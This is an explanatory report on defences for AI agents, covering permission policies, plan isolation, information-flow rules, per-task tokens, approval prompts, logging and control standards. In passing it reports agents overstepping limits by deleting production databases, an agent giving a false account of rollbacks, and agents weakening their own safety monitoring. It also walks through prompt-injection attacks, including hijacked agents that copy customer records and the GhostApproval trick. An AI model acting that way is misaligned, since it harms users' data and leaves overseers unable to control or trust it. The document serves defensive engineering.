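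Some loss is hard to avoid. Alice's to-do list is in an email that the privileged model is not supposed to read, so a strict version of CaMeL can't plan the steps in it. CaMeL handles open-ended tasks partly by not doing them. It also requires changes to the agent's internals, as Shi and colleagues point out, whereas developers can add Progent to an existing agent.

Ji and colleagues found a way around the separation. In their smart-home test, the owner asks the agent to give their daughter access to the front door and says her ID is in a recent message. CaMeL correctly plans to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker has added text with a different ID to the message, and the quarantined model returns that ID instead. CaMeL then follows its plan as written but grants access to the attacker.

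Least privilege would not have helped here either, because the task required permission to let one person in. The attack works only if the owner asks the agent to take an ID from a message that an outsider can alter, so CaMeL still protects against simpler hijacks. A rule that accepted the ID only from the daughter's own account would stop this attack, but someone would have to think to write it.

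*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the design to systems with several agents, where text planted in a database can pass from the agent that reads it to another agent. The receiving agent needs a way to identify messages that contain an outsider's words. The separation fails if its privileged model treats such a message as a trusted request.

### SEAgent's rules about information flow

Operating systems have long used mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets limits that a file's owner can't relax. Ji and colleagues adapt this approach to agents in SEAgent. Every tool carries labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive its action is, and how private and trustworthy its output is. Databases and other agents carry labels too.

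While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of where information has gone. If an agent reads a text message and then asks another agent to uninstall an app, the graph shows a path from the message through both agents to the uninstalling tool. Before each tool call, SEAgent compares the path with its rules and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. One rule blocks any path from unfiltered outside text to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change. The agents can't get around this rule by rewording the request, because it depends on the path and the labels.

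Ji and colleagues wrote four such rules for their tests. They recommend that developers or service providers assign the labels, but in the experiments a language model proposed the labels and people checked them. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.14% to 0%. The rate was 0.82% with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that gives each tool its own isolated model.

Those attacks mostly came through tool results. Ji and colleagues also planted instructions in a reference database used by IsolateGPT's central planner, and 43 to 55% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the type of harm. IsolateGPT had no isolation at that level. SEAgent also blocked all of these attacks, because one of its four rules covers databases.

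A system that refused every request would also score 0%, so the figure means little unless it is read alongside task completion. Ji and colleagues measured that on a different benchmark of 214 tasks, API-Bank. With SEAgent's memory component, 68.29% of tool calls were correct on average, compared with 72.97% for an unprotected agent. They call the difference modest, but in tasks that needed two tools, the rate fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. In a simpler version of the benchmark without the memory component, SEAgent did better than the unprotected agent on some groups of tasks and worse on others.

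That simpler version produced only two false alarms. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before saving a health record or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms but also let anyone who can edit a Wikipedia page get text past the rule.

The invented company would run into this problem immediately. A customer's bug report is unfiltered outside text, and changing the invoice code is at least a moderately sensitive action, so the rule would probably block the repair as well as the theft. The company could have SEAgent ask the developer instead of blocking the change, or run a separate agent that turns each report into a form with fixed fields. Both options have drawbacks, and a team under pressure may prefer to label customer reports as trusted.

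SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule, the opposite of Progent's default and of Saltzer and Schroeder's advice. This keeps false alarms low but leaves accidents largely uncovered. None of the four rules would have applied to the PocketOS deletion. Ji and colleagues indirectly acknowledge this gap by assuming that an agent exceeds its privileges only when an attacker prompts it. Users can also weaken the "mandatory" controls by choosing to always allow a certain pattern.

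### Comparing the three

| | Progent | CaMeL | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | The tools and inputs in each call | The sequence of steps | The path information takes to a tool |
| Who sets the limits | A language model for each task, plus fixed rules from people | A privileged model, from the user's request | Developers, with labels that a model may draft |
| Attack success on AgentDojo | 39.9% without, 1.0% with | Much lower than with simpler defences | 39.14% without, 0% with |
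| Task completion | About the same on AgentDojo | Modest loss on AgentDojo | 72.97% without and 68.29% with, on API-Bank |
| Action that nobody foresaw | Blocked unless approved | Not in the plan | Allowed |

The attack figures for Progent and SEAgent come from separate experiments, so the difference between 1.0% and 0% doesn't show that SEAgent is safer. The last row matters more for a company whose agent can deploy software or delete data, because nobody had foreseen the actions that caused the accidents at Replit and PocketOS. Progent's default suits such an agent better. SEAgent follows the whole path of a request, so it has the advantage when a harmful request passes through several agents before reaching a tool.

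All of these results are based on existing attacks, and an attacker who knows about a defence will write something different. Shi and colleagues tried three adapted attacks on Progent. One told the policy model to allow all tools if it was updating a policy, another added a reminder to permit whatever the attack needed, and the third used a program to search for effective wording. Attack success rose only slightly, even though the simulated user approved every expansion. This is encouraging, but Shi and colleagues built Progent and also chose the attacks. A rival team found the weakness in CaMeL by looking for one.

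SEAgent enforces its rules without a model that an attacker could persuade. Its labels are a more likely target, because one tool wrongly marked as trusted opens an attack path that no rule covers. The company would have to recheck the labels whenever it added a tool or a supplier changed one. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that people make mistakes when they have to translate their intentions into an unfamiliar specification language, and the company would have to set 400 labels, five for each of 80 tools.

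Progent divides this work sensibly. People write a few permanent rules for every task, and a model drafts the rest for each particular task. The model's rules can't allow a call that a permanent rule forbids. The invented company could use two permanent rules to forbid its coding agent to delete repositories or change who has access to them, which would remove 80 of the 200 pairs. The model would then decide which of the remaining 120 a bug fix needs. If it allowed too many, the agent still couldn't delete a repository through any tool that Progent checks.

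## Issuing credentials for a single task

Progent restricts only the calls it checks, so it cannot stop a thief who has copied the agent's token from using it. A company can limit what the thief can do by building the restrictions into the credential itself. The agent then starts work without any token for GitHub or the cloud, and at each step it receives one that permits only that step and soon expires.

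OWASP recommends issuing credentials for a single task in several of its agentic categories. Descope, a company that sells login software, quotes OWASP's advice for ASI03 as issuing "short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens per task" and giving each agent a separate identity that limits what its tokens can allow.

### From request to expiry

The process has five steps:

1. The agent's software proves which program it is, without using a stored password.
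2. A broker, a separate service that controls the company's credentials, checks the program, the person it is working for and the task.
3. The broker issues a token for one target system (the token's "audience"), with a narrow scope and a short life.
4. The target system checks the token's signature, audience, scope and expiry time on every request.
5. The token expires, or the broker revokes it when the task ends.

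The first step can't rely on a password, because the program would have to store it and the company would again have a standing secret to protect. Workload identity solves this by having the platform that runs a program (the "workload") confirm its identity. SPIFFE is one framework for this. A NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists it among the standards under consideration for agents. According to Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, each agent receives a certificate that depends on the environment it runs in, and must periodically prove its identity again.

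Workload identity federation lets one organisation's systems accept proof of identity issued by another. For example, a job in GitHub Actions can request from GitHub a signed statement that names its repository, branch and workflow. If the company has set up its cloud provider to trust statements about that workflow, the provider checks the signature and returns temporary credentials for a role. The pipeline then has no permanent cloud key for an attacker to steal.

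This check verifies which program is requesting the credential, but it doesn't cover what the model has just read. An agent that has read a malicious bug report still passes because it is the same program on the same server.

### What the broker needs to know

Hartman, an instructor at the SANS training institute, has proposed a design called Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A). One half of the broker checks each request against the company's policy but holds no credentials. The other half issues tokens only when it receives an approval signed by the first half.

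In Hartman's example, an agent reads performance figures from Amazon's cloud, queries a database, opens a support ticket and notifies staff on Slack. Normally it would hold four long-lived credentials from the start. With the broker, it first receives a 60-second, read-only token for the performance figures, and must request another token before querying the database. Hartman argues that an attacker who compromises the agent at this point can't reach the other three services, because the agent has no credentials for them yet.

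That is true of a thief who copies the token, but a hijacked agent can request the next one. Its certificate is still valid, and querying the database is part of its job. The broker can refuse only if it has enough information about the task to detect that the request doesn't fit. In Hartman's design, the agent sends a description of what it needs, and the broker also considers the agent's usual behaviour. A description written by a hijacked model is weak evidence. The harness could more safely record the task from the developer's request before the model reads any outside text. Progent drafts its first policy the same way.

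### Exchanging one token for another

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), which engineers usually call RFC 8693, defines a standard way to do the third step. A program sends the authorisation server a "subject token", which identifies the person it is working for, and may add an "actor token", which identifies the program. It can also specify the target system and the scope it wants. If the server approves the request, it returns a new token, which can grant much narrower access than the old one.

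A request can name several targets, but the program is then asking for every scope at every target:

rights = targets × scopes.

Suppose the coding agent needs three rights: to read code on GitHub, to write code on GitHub, and to read logs in the cloud. If it requests one token for both targets with the scopes "read" and "write", it is requesting four rights, because both scopes apply to both targets. The fourth would let it change the logs. The agent can avoid this by making a separate request for each target.

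The exchange does not cancel the old token, and revoking the old token doesn't cancel the new one unless the company builds that in. If an employee loses access at noon, an hour-long token issued at 11:59 could work until 12:59. Jones and colleagues also warn that if a server doesn't check which program is requesting the exchange, anyone with one stolen token can trade it for others.

The standard lets the server set a credential's lifetime, and its examples use one minute and one hour. The GitHub and Amazon limits in this table come from those companies' documentation.

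| Credential | Lifetime | How narrow it can be |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained GitHub personal access token | Can be indefinite if no policy forbids it | Named repositories and specific permissions |
| GitHub App installation token | One hour | Up to 500 named repositories and a subset of the app's permissions |
| Temporary credentials for an Amazon role | At most 12 hours | The actions and resources in the role's policy |
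| Exchanged OAuth token | Set by the server | Named targets and scopes |
| CB4A token | Seconds to minutes | One service, for the current step |

An app token is usually a better choice for an agent than a fine-grained personal token. The personal token can be just as narrow in scope, but it belongs to a developer and someone has to remember to replace it.

If a thief finds a token at a random moment in its life, it will remain valid for half its lifetime on average, which is 30 seconds for a one-minute token and 45 days for a 90-day one. Short lifetimes therefore help most when tokens leak through files, logs and old commits. GitGuardian found many leaked secrets still valid after four years, whereas a one-hour token would have expired within an hour of being issued. Short lifetimes help much less against fast attacks and mistakes. The PocketOS agent deleted the database in nine seconds,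 which even a one-minute token would have allowed, so the company would have needed a token with a narrower scope to prevent the deletion.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post about agent identity, points out that most tokens are "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever presents them. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), in which the agent signs each request with a private key and the target checks that the key matches the token. A thief with only the token can't use it, but a hijacked agent still can because its software has the key.

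### The invoice fix with three tokens

When the developer asks the invented company's agent to fix the date format, the harness records the developer's name and the invoice repository. The broker then issues separate tokens for the three parts of the job.

| Step | What the token permits | Who uses it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Reading the invoice repository | The agent's GitHub tool | When the agent has finished reading, or after an hour |
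| Open a pull request | Writing code and pull requests in the invoice repository | The agent's GitHub tool | When the pull request is open, or after an hour |
| Deploy | Releasing the invoice service | The build pipeline, after a person has merged the change | When the deployment job ends |

The agent never holds the deployment token, and nobody issues a token for the customer database because the task doesn't need one. Suppose the customer's bug report again contains an instruction to copy 500 customer records into the public documentation repository. The hijacked agent could ask for access to the database and the repository, but the broker would find neither in the task record and could refuse. The agent could still write a harmful change to the invoice page, so the pull request's reviewer would have to notice it.

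The token for the pull request is meant for proposing a change, but it could let the agent put that change straight into the main branch. On GitHub, permission to write code covers every branch of a repository unless a rule protects some of them, and it also allows the holder to merge a pull request. The company should add a rule that requires review before any change reaches the main branch. It could also have a small program that doesn't use a model take the agent's proposed change and open the pull request, so that the agent never uses write access.

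None of these tokens should enter the model's context. A separate process can add each token to the outgoing request, as with the model key in a build pipeline. The agent's other tools must not be able to reach that process, which they could do in Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

### MCP and the ban on passing tokens through

If a different task requires a customer record, the agent reaches the database through an MCP server. The server receives one token from the agent and needs another to log in to the database, so the company has to control both.

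For the first token, Model Context Protocol requires the agent's client to name the server it will use the token with. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires each server to reject any token not issued for it. Without that check, a malicious weather forecast server could receive a token from the agent and present it to the company's database server.

The server can take a shortcut on the second login by forwarding the agent's token to the system behind it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) calls this "token passthrough" and describes it as an anti-pattern. The current specification forbids it and requires the server to use a separate token, issued by that system's own authorisation server.

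Descope suggests two ways to comply. The MCP server can use token exchange, so that the new token still identifies the developer and the database can check what that developer may see. Or the server can log in with a credential from a vault, a protected store for secrets. The second option is easier with old databases, but every request then reaches the database under the same account. The MCP server alone has to enforce each user's limits, and a bug in it would make it another confused deputy.

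The specification also allows tokens that are too broad. A server should specify which scopes a client needs for an operation. If the server doesn't, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. This list is meant to cover only basic functions, but a developer who publishes all the scopes there will give every new agent full access. The specification recommends short-lived access tokens but doesn't set a lifetime. It also describes how clients can request refresh tokens, which the Agentic AI Foundation considers useful for long-running tasks. A stolen refresh token would remove much of the benefit of short lifetimes. The server must regularly replace refresh tokens for clients that can't store their own secret securely.

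OWASP's February 2026 guide to building MCP servers is stricter than the MCP specification, which makes authorisation optional. FlowHunt's *MCP Authentication and Authorization* reports that the guide requires remote servers to use OAuth 2.1 and OpenID Connect, a standard for proving who a user is. Descope adds that the guide recommends logging, short-lived credentials and the ability to revoke access on demand, and that the specification doesn't address auditing or revocation. The guide ends with a checklist for servers about to go into production, which FlowHunt's *MCP Security Checklist* reproduces under OWASP's title, the "MCP Security Minimum Bar".

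### The agent's identity and the user's

When the coding agent opens the pull request, GitHub has to record an author. The company could give the agent its own identity or have it act as the developer who requested the change, and security engineers disagree about which is safer.

The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, argues for governing agents as "verifiable, auditable identities", with controls comparable to those for people and service accounts. It says existing systems assume long-lived accounts, while agents come and go and change quickly. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners also advise a distinct identity for each agent. Auth0 says this lets a company cut off a misbehaving agent without locking out the person it works for. A separate identity can also have fewer rights than the user, and it closes the attribution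 gap. Some agents have no user, such as one that deletes expired customer accounts overnight without a request from any employee.

Tying an agent's access to the person using it matters most when one agent serves many people. Suppose 200 employees use the same HR assistant. It must be able to read every salary, because the HR director may ask about any of them. If the database checks only the assistant's identity, the assistant has the same access when an intern asks as when the director does, and the company depends on the model to refuse the intern. Limiting the assistant to the rights of the person asking lets the database block the intern's request whatever the model does. A person's access through the assistant also ends when they leave the company. Steve Wilson of OWASP recommends this approach.

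A company can do both, because a separate identity mainly establishes who acted, while the tie to a person limits what the agent may do. NIST's blog post takes this position. It wants agents to be "first-class entities" with their own credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. If P is what the person may do, A is what the company allows the agent to do, and T is what the task needs, the token should permit only the actions in all three sets:

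P ∩ A ∩ T.

The senior developer can reach 40 repositories, the company might allow the coding agent to work in 12 of them, and the invoice fix needs one, so the token covers only that one. If an intern without access to the invoice repository makes the same request, no action is in all three sets, so the broker issues no token. No person starts the agent that deletes expired accounts at night, so the company would have to define P for the system that does.

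Token exchange can record both the developer's identity and the agent's. Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation, where the token would identify only the developer to GitHub, from delegation, where the token lists the developer as its subject and the agent in a field called "act". If a manager agent passed the job to the coding agent, the token can also list the manager as an earlier actor. Another field, "may_act", lists who may act for the developer. A server that checks this field would refuse a false agent called "Admin Helper", even if that agent had obtained the developer's token.

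The target system must base its access decision only on the subject and the current actor; earlier actors are listed for information. In Snyk's fictional health-tech company, the token for the HR database would name the data scientist as the subject, the operations agent as the current actor and the charting agent as an earlier actor. The database could refuse the request because the data scientist has no right to HR records. The charting agent's name would mainly help anyone investigating the request.

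Companies can't yet rely on every service to interpret these records correctly. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent the acting agent across different kinds of token. *Agentic JWT* (2025) proposes also recording a fingerprint calculated from the agent's prompt, tools and configuration, which should reveal whether anyone has altered the agent since the company approved it. But the fingerprint doesn't cover the bug reports an agent reads, so it would presumably remain valid after the agent read a malicious one.

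### What can still go wrong

Narrow tokens don't help when the agent that causes harm is authorized to take the harmful action. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a demonstration by Unit 42 in which a financial assistant asked a research agent for market news. The research agent was malicious and hid an instruction in its reply, and the assistant bought ten shares without telling the user. Kolhe, who works for the login company Okta, blames a failure to narrow permissions as work passed between agents. But by Kolhe's account, the financial assistant made the trade, and trading was one of its functions, so a narrower token for the research agent would not have prevented it. The assistant needed a separate trading token that the broker would issue only for a trade the user had requested.

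Kolhe is broadly right that, under OAuth, an agent has to ask the authorisation server for a narrower token to give a helper part of its access, because it can't restrict the token it already holds. Formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits let the holder add restrictions that nobody can later remove. With either, the coding agent could limit its token to a single folder before passing it to a spelling checker, without contacting a server. Kolhe says no major identity provider supports these formats natively.

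Many services, like Railway, don't offer token scopes that match a task. NIST adds that ordinary API keys typically give access to everything a service offers. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST that agents and their users expect fine-grained results from access systems that are still maturing. The Rich Authorization Requests standard allows much more detailed permissions than a list of scopes, but only on services that adopt it.

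A broker can get around this by keeping the broad key itself and forwarding only the requests that fit the task. PocketOS could have had a small program that held the Railway token and forwarded only requests about domains. The agent could then have searched every file without finding a key that could be used to delete databases.

This makes the broker a more valuable target. Hartman cites the LiteLLM attack as a warning, because companies use LiteLLM as a gateway that holds keys for many AI services. It is an imperfect example, since the malware affected any machine that installed the package, not only gateways, but the warning applies to every broker, including Hartman's. If the broker is split in two, a thief who breaks into the policy half finds no stored credentials but could still approve requests. If the thief also controlled one registered agent, they could get the other half to issue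 the tokens.

CB4A also plants canary credentials, which are fake keys that no legitimate task would use. If an agent tries one, the broker revokes all of the agent's credentials and alerts the security team. This would probably catch an agent that tries any key it finds, as the one at PocketOS did, but not a hijacked agent that asks the broker for a token in the normal way.

A broker outage also stops every agent if every step needs a new token. Some developers will therefore want to keep a permanent key for emergencies, which would bring back the risk the broker was meant to remove.

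### Guidance and standards

OWASP's first *Securing Agentic Applications* guide advised managing credentials throughout an agent's life. Entro Security's *Practical Takeaways from the OWASP Securing Agentic Apps Guide* quotes its advice to provision agents securely, store and rotate their keys with a secrets manager, and reliably remove their access at the end. Rotation is weaker than issuing a token per task, because a key that changes every 30 days can still be stolen between changes. OWASP's second version, from November 2026, covers identity and access controls for single agents and groups of agents, and protection while they run.

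NIST is still preparing its main contribution. In its February concept paper, it asked the public, among other things, how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to handle an agent that combines data from several sources into an answer its user may not be allowed to see. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses. In November, the abstract for his talk still described the resulting demonstration project as planned. Booth and colleagues want the project to produce a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products.

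In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens. They are not specific to agents, but Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, says they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, which any broker has to do. In October, NIST followed *Back to the Future* with a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

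The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has more proposals than finished work on agents. Hartman counts over 20 individual drafts and three working groups that deal with parts of the problem. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and its submission doesn't mean the IETF has agreed to it. CB4A and McGuinness's proposal are both individual drafts, and the April version of McGuinness's was due to expire on 29 October 2026. Token exchange is a published IETF standard, so a company can build on it now with much less risk that the rules will change.

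Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) points out that MCP's specification doesn't cover agent identity, delegation or audit, which leaves them to whoever runs the server. NIST's concept paper limits its first project to agents inside an organisation. Agents that customers bring are harder to control, because a customer may give the agent a password, and the company may then be unable to tell the agent from the customer.

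## Human approval, logging and shutdown

The hypothetical company's agent can write a harmful change to the invoice page even if its token only covers the invoice repository. In addition to limiting access, OWASP recommends three controls: having a person approve certain actions beforehand, logging what the agent does, and preparing a way to shut it down.

### Which actions need a person

Human approval is most useful for actions that the company can't undo, that use unusual privileges, or that reach people outside it. Examples are deleting a database, changing who can open a repository, and emailing customers. In its taxonomy, OWASP recommends requiring explicit approval for tool calls with financial, medical or administrative effects, and having a person check AI-written code before it runs with elevated privileges. Low-risk approvals should be automatic, so that reviewers have time for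 the rest.

An action's risk can depend on where the agent performs it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform whose agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because an agent could otherwise edit its own settings and change when it has to ask.

The invented company could let its coding agent read code and edit a separate branch freely, but require approval to merge a change, deploy it, delete anything or alter access. The invoice fix would then need two approvals. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

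The approver needs to know what an action will do, which a command often doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds uninformative approval prompts in 31 of 290 reports about agents and files. Approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code is in that file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that prompts make consequences and reversibility clearer, and that users be able to refuse one action without ruling out the whole approach.

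For the invoice fix, a good deployment prompt would show the changed lines, the service they affect, who asked for the work and whether the company can restore the old version. It should also make clear that nobody can recall invoices once customers have received them.

### Overwhelmed and misled reviewers

OWASP's threat T10 is overwhelming the human in the loop. An attacker floods the reviewer with requests, adds false time pressure or makes each decision very complicated, until the reviewer approves requests without reading them.

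Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) is, in Microsoft's description, the abuse of "user trust and authority bias" to obtain unsafe approvals or sensitive information. A single request may be enough. In an OWASP scenario, planted text makes an AI office assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and an employee then pays the invoice. Removing the agent's access to the company's bank account wouldn't prevent this, because the employee makes the payment.

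OWASP's remedies for T10 include AI-written summaries that help reviewers decide faster, but these could make ASI09 worse because a hijacked agent could write a false one. The harness should show reviewers the file, recipient or amount taken directly from the tool call, and display the model's explanation separately. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* recommends making high-impact requests look different from routine ones.

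### How often people catch a dangerous request

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, perhaps because they think harder about plans or because they have stronger preferences about a plan than about a single command.

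An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop checking closely what they approve. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, once in each session, replaced a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An attacker using T10 could exploit this decline by having the agent make 50 harmless requests first.

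Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode's checks, which blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports how often the person and auto mode disagreed, and the other two figures in this table can be found by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both auto mode and a human check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone.

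People may be more careful with their own production database than these testers were with a stranger's test project. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits if the agent can work without interruptions. The experiment's results don't include how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, had at least one blocked action in about 10% of sessions, but that figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false alarms.

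In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so careful code review does not guarantee careful review of the agent's actions.

Warning developers about the risks may not be enough. Among surveyed developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many actions they approve. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or production changes without reading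 them. The survey shows only associations, and its volunteers don't represent all developers.

Writing rules in advance doesn't necessarily stop an agent from overreaching. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond the user's request. The study compared approving each action, automated review, and plain-language rules that participants wrote about consequences such as spending or deleting. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, the participants' rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people had explicitly approved most of the overreach at runtime. The participants had no professional software background, so a security team might write better rules.

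A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, and 80 of those 105 involved automatic approval.

A company should ask for approval rarely, and only when the answer matters. Meta's Rule of Two allows a risky combination of properties if a person approves the agent's actions, but approval provides little protection if that person sees hundreds of requests a day. An automated check can handle routine commands, although it will miss some attacks. Apollo Research, a safety testing company, wrote attacks specifically to get past Anthropic's auto mode. At first 12% succeeded, and 7% did after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

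OWASP also recommends limiting how many requests an agent can send to its reviewers. If the coding agent normally sends two approval requests per task and suddenly sends thirty, the harness could pause it and alert somebody.

### GhostApproval

Even an attentive reviewer can't make a good decision if the approval prompt is inaccurate. In July 2026, the security company Wiz disclosed such a flaw in six coding assistants. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes how a malicious repository could make an assistant write to a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's computer. In several of the assistants, the prompt showed only the name of a harmless project file. A developer who approved the edit could unknowingly give an attacker a way to log in to the machine.

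In Claude Code, the model had identified the real file in its reasoning, but the approval prompt didn't show it. Windsurf and Amazon Q had a more basic fault. They wrote the change to disk first, then Windsurf displayed "Accept" and "Reject" buttons and Amazon Q offered an "Undo" button. Augment wrote the file without asking.

The vendors disagreed about whose problem this was:

- Amazon, Google and Cursor treated it as a vulnerability and fixed it.
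- Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but, as Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* noted, had not released fixes when Wiz published.
- Anthropic rejected the report as "outside our current threat model", because the user had chosen to trust the folder and had then approved the edit.

Claude Code now warns users before such a write. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, so the original warning may not have covered the case Wiz tested.

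The user's approval shouldn't count in this case, because the user approved a different edit from the one that took place. Anthropic's argument still has some force, since no tool can protect a user who trusts every folder and approves every request. Wiz advises vendors to work out an edit's real destination before asking for approval, warn clearly if it is outside the project, and write nothing until the user agrees.

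### What a log has to contain

OWASP calls the threat of inadequate logs "repudiation and untraceability" (T8). In one of its scenarios, an attacker alters a financial system's records to hide transactions. In another, a company can't show a regulator whether its agent followed the rules. T8 is probably common, because only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

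Suppose the invented company finds 500 customer records in its public documentation repository, and its agent was still using the broad GitHub token when they appeared. A useful log entry for their publication would contain the time and the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User | The developer who asked for the invoice fix |
| Agent | The coding agent, with its version |
| Credential | An identifier for the GitHub token, never the token itself |
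| Tool call | Save a file |
| Parameters | The public documentation repository, the file's name and a fingerprint of its contents |
| Result | Success, with GitHub's identifier for the change |
| Chain of delegation | Developer to coding agent, under the invoice task's number |

If another agent had passed the job on, the last field would list it too. The company should also log every decision by an automated check or human approver. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* defines four outcomes: allow, deny, escalate to a person, and allow with a warning.

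An investigator could start with GitHub's record of the change and look for the same identifier in the harness's log. A match suggests that the agent made the change, rather than someone who had stolen its token. Working backwards through the log, the investigator finds a database query that returned 500 records. Before running that query, the agent had opened the customer's bug report, and the copy saved in the log contains a hidden instruction to copy the records. The developer had originally asked only about a date format.

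This sequence strongly suggests a hijack, although a log can't prove why a model chose an action. The investigator could run the agent on the same report in a sandbox with fake records to see whether it acts the same way again. Asking the agent for an explanation would add little because its answer could be false, as the Replit agent's statement about rollbacks was. The investigator should then search for every other task in which an agent opened that report, and may have to work quickly because some laws set deadlines for reporting a breach.

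The log is itself a security risk, because it will contain a second copy of the 500 customer records if it stores the full result of every tool call. The company can store record numbers instead, but it needs to keep the full text of emails and reports from outsiders, because an attacker may delete the originals. Few people should be able to read this log, and the company should delete old entries on a schedule.

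OWASP recommends cryptographically signed logs that nobody can alter. One common technique links each entry to the one before it. If eᵢ is the i-th entry and H is a function that calculates a short fingerprint, the log stores

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Changing or removing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a separate system. The chain also can't reveal actions that the harness never logged, but the investigator can find some of them by comparing the harness's log with GitHub's and the cloud provider's records.

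In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had found two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring. This is a good reason to keep logs and controls outside an agent's permissions. The harness should write the log and send each entry to storage that the agent can't change with its credentials.

### The Agent Control Standard

A company that uses agents from several vendors may have to set up checks and logs differently for each one. The Agent Control Standard (ACS), which OWASP took over in September 2026, is meant to provide a common method. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) dates the standard's first public version to 27 May. Fogel's company, Pillar, sells agent security and helped found the project.

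*Agent Control Standard*, the project's README file, states that a company should be able to inspect what is in an agent, trace what it did, and step in while it runs. An Agent Bill of Materials lists the agent's models, tools and other parts, and must be updated as they change. For tracing, the standard uses OpenTelemetry and OCSF, existing formats for software activity and security events, so a company can send the records to tools it already has.

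Intervention works through hooks, points where the software running the agent pauses to consult another program, called a Guardian Agent. BriefGlance's *New Open Standard Aims to Tame Autonomous AI Agents for Enterprise Use* reports that a hook can run when the agent receives input, calls a tool, executes code or stores a memory. The Guardian Agent compares the proposed action with the company's policy. It can permit, deny or modify the action, ask a person, or defer the decision.

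The host, the software that runs the agent, enforces the guardian's decisions. When the hijacked coding agent tries to save the customer records, the host would consult the guardian first and wouldn't run the tool if the guardian refused. The model can't skip this step, because it only produces the request. But the host has to call the hook every time and follow the answer. Cursor never checked some built-in commands against its allowlist, and a host could make the same mistake with hooks. Like Progent's checks, hooks don't stop a thief with a copied token.

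OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* emphasises that companies can reuse policies across agent frameworks, but each company still has to write them. A company would need a rule against putting customer data in public repositories, and the guardian would need a way to tell which data is customer data and which repositories are public. Fogel describes the standard as a small mandatory core with optional layers, and vendors decide how to implement it. Two products could therefore both support the standard and offer very different protection.

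The launch announcement on Business Wire calls ACS the "implementation layer" that other frameworks lack. This oversells the initial release, which consists mainly of definitions and requirements. According to the README, a sample guardian is planned for version 1, and version 3 is planned to include changes that would let MCP itself support denials and modifications.

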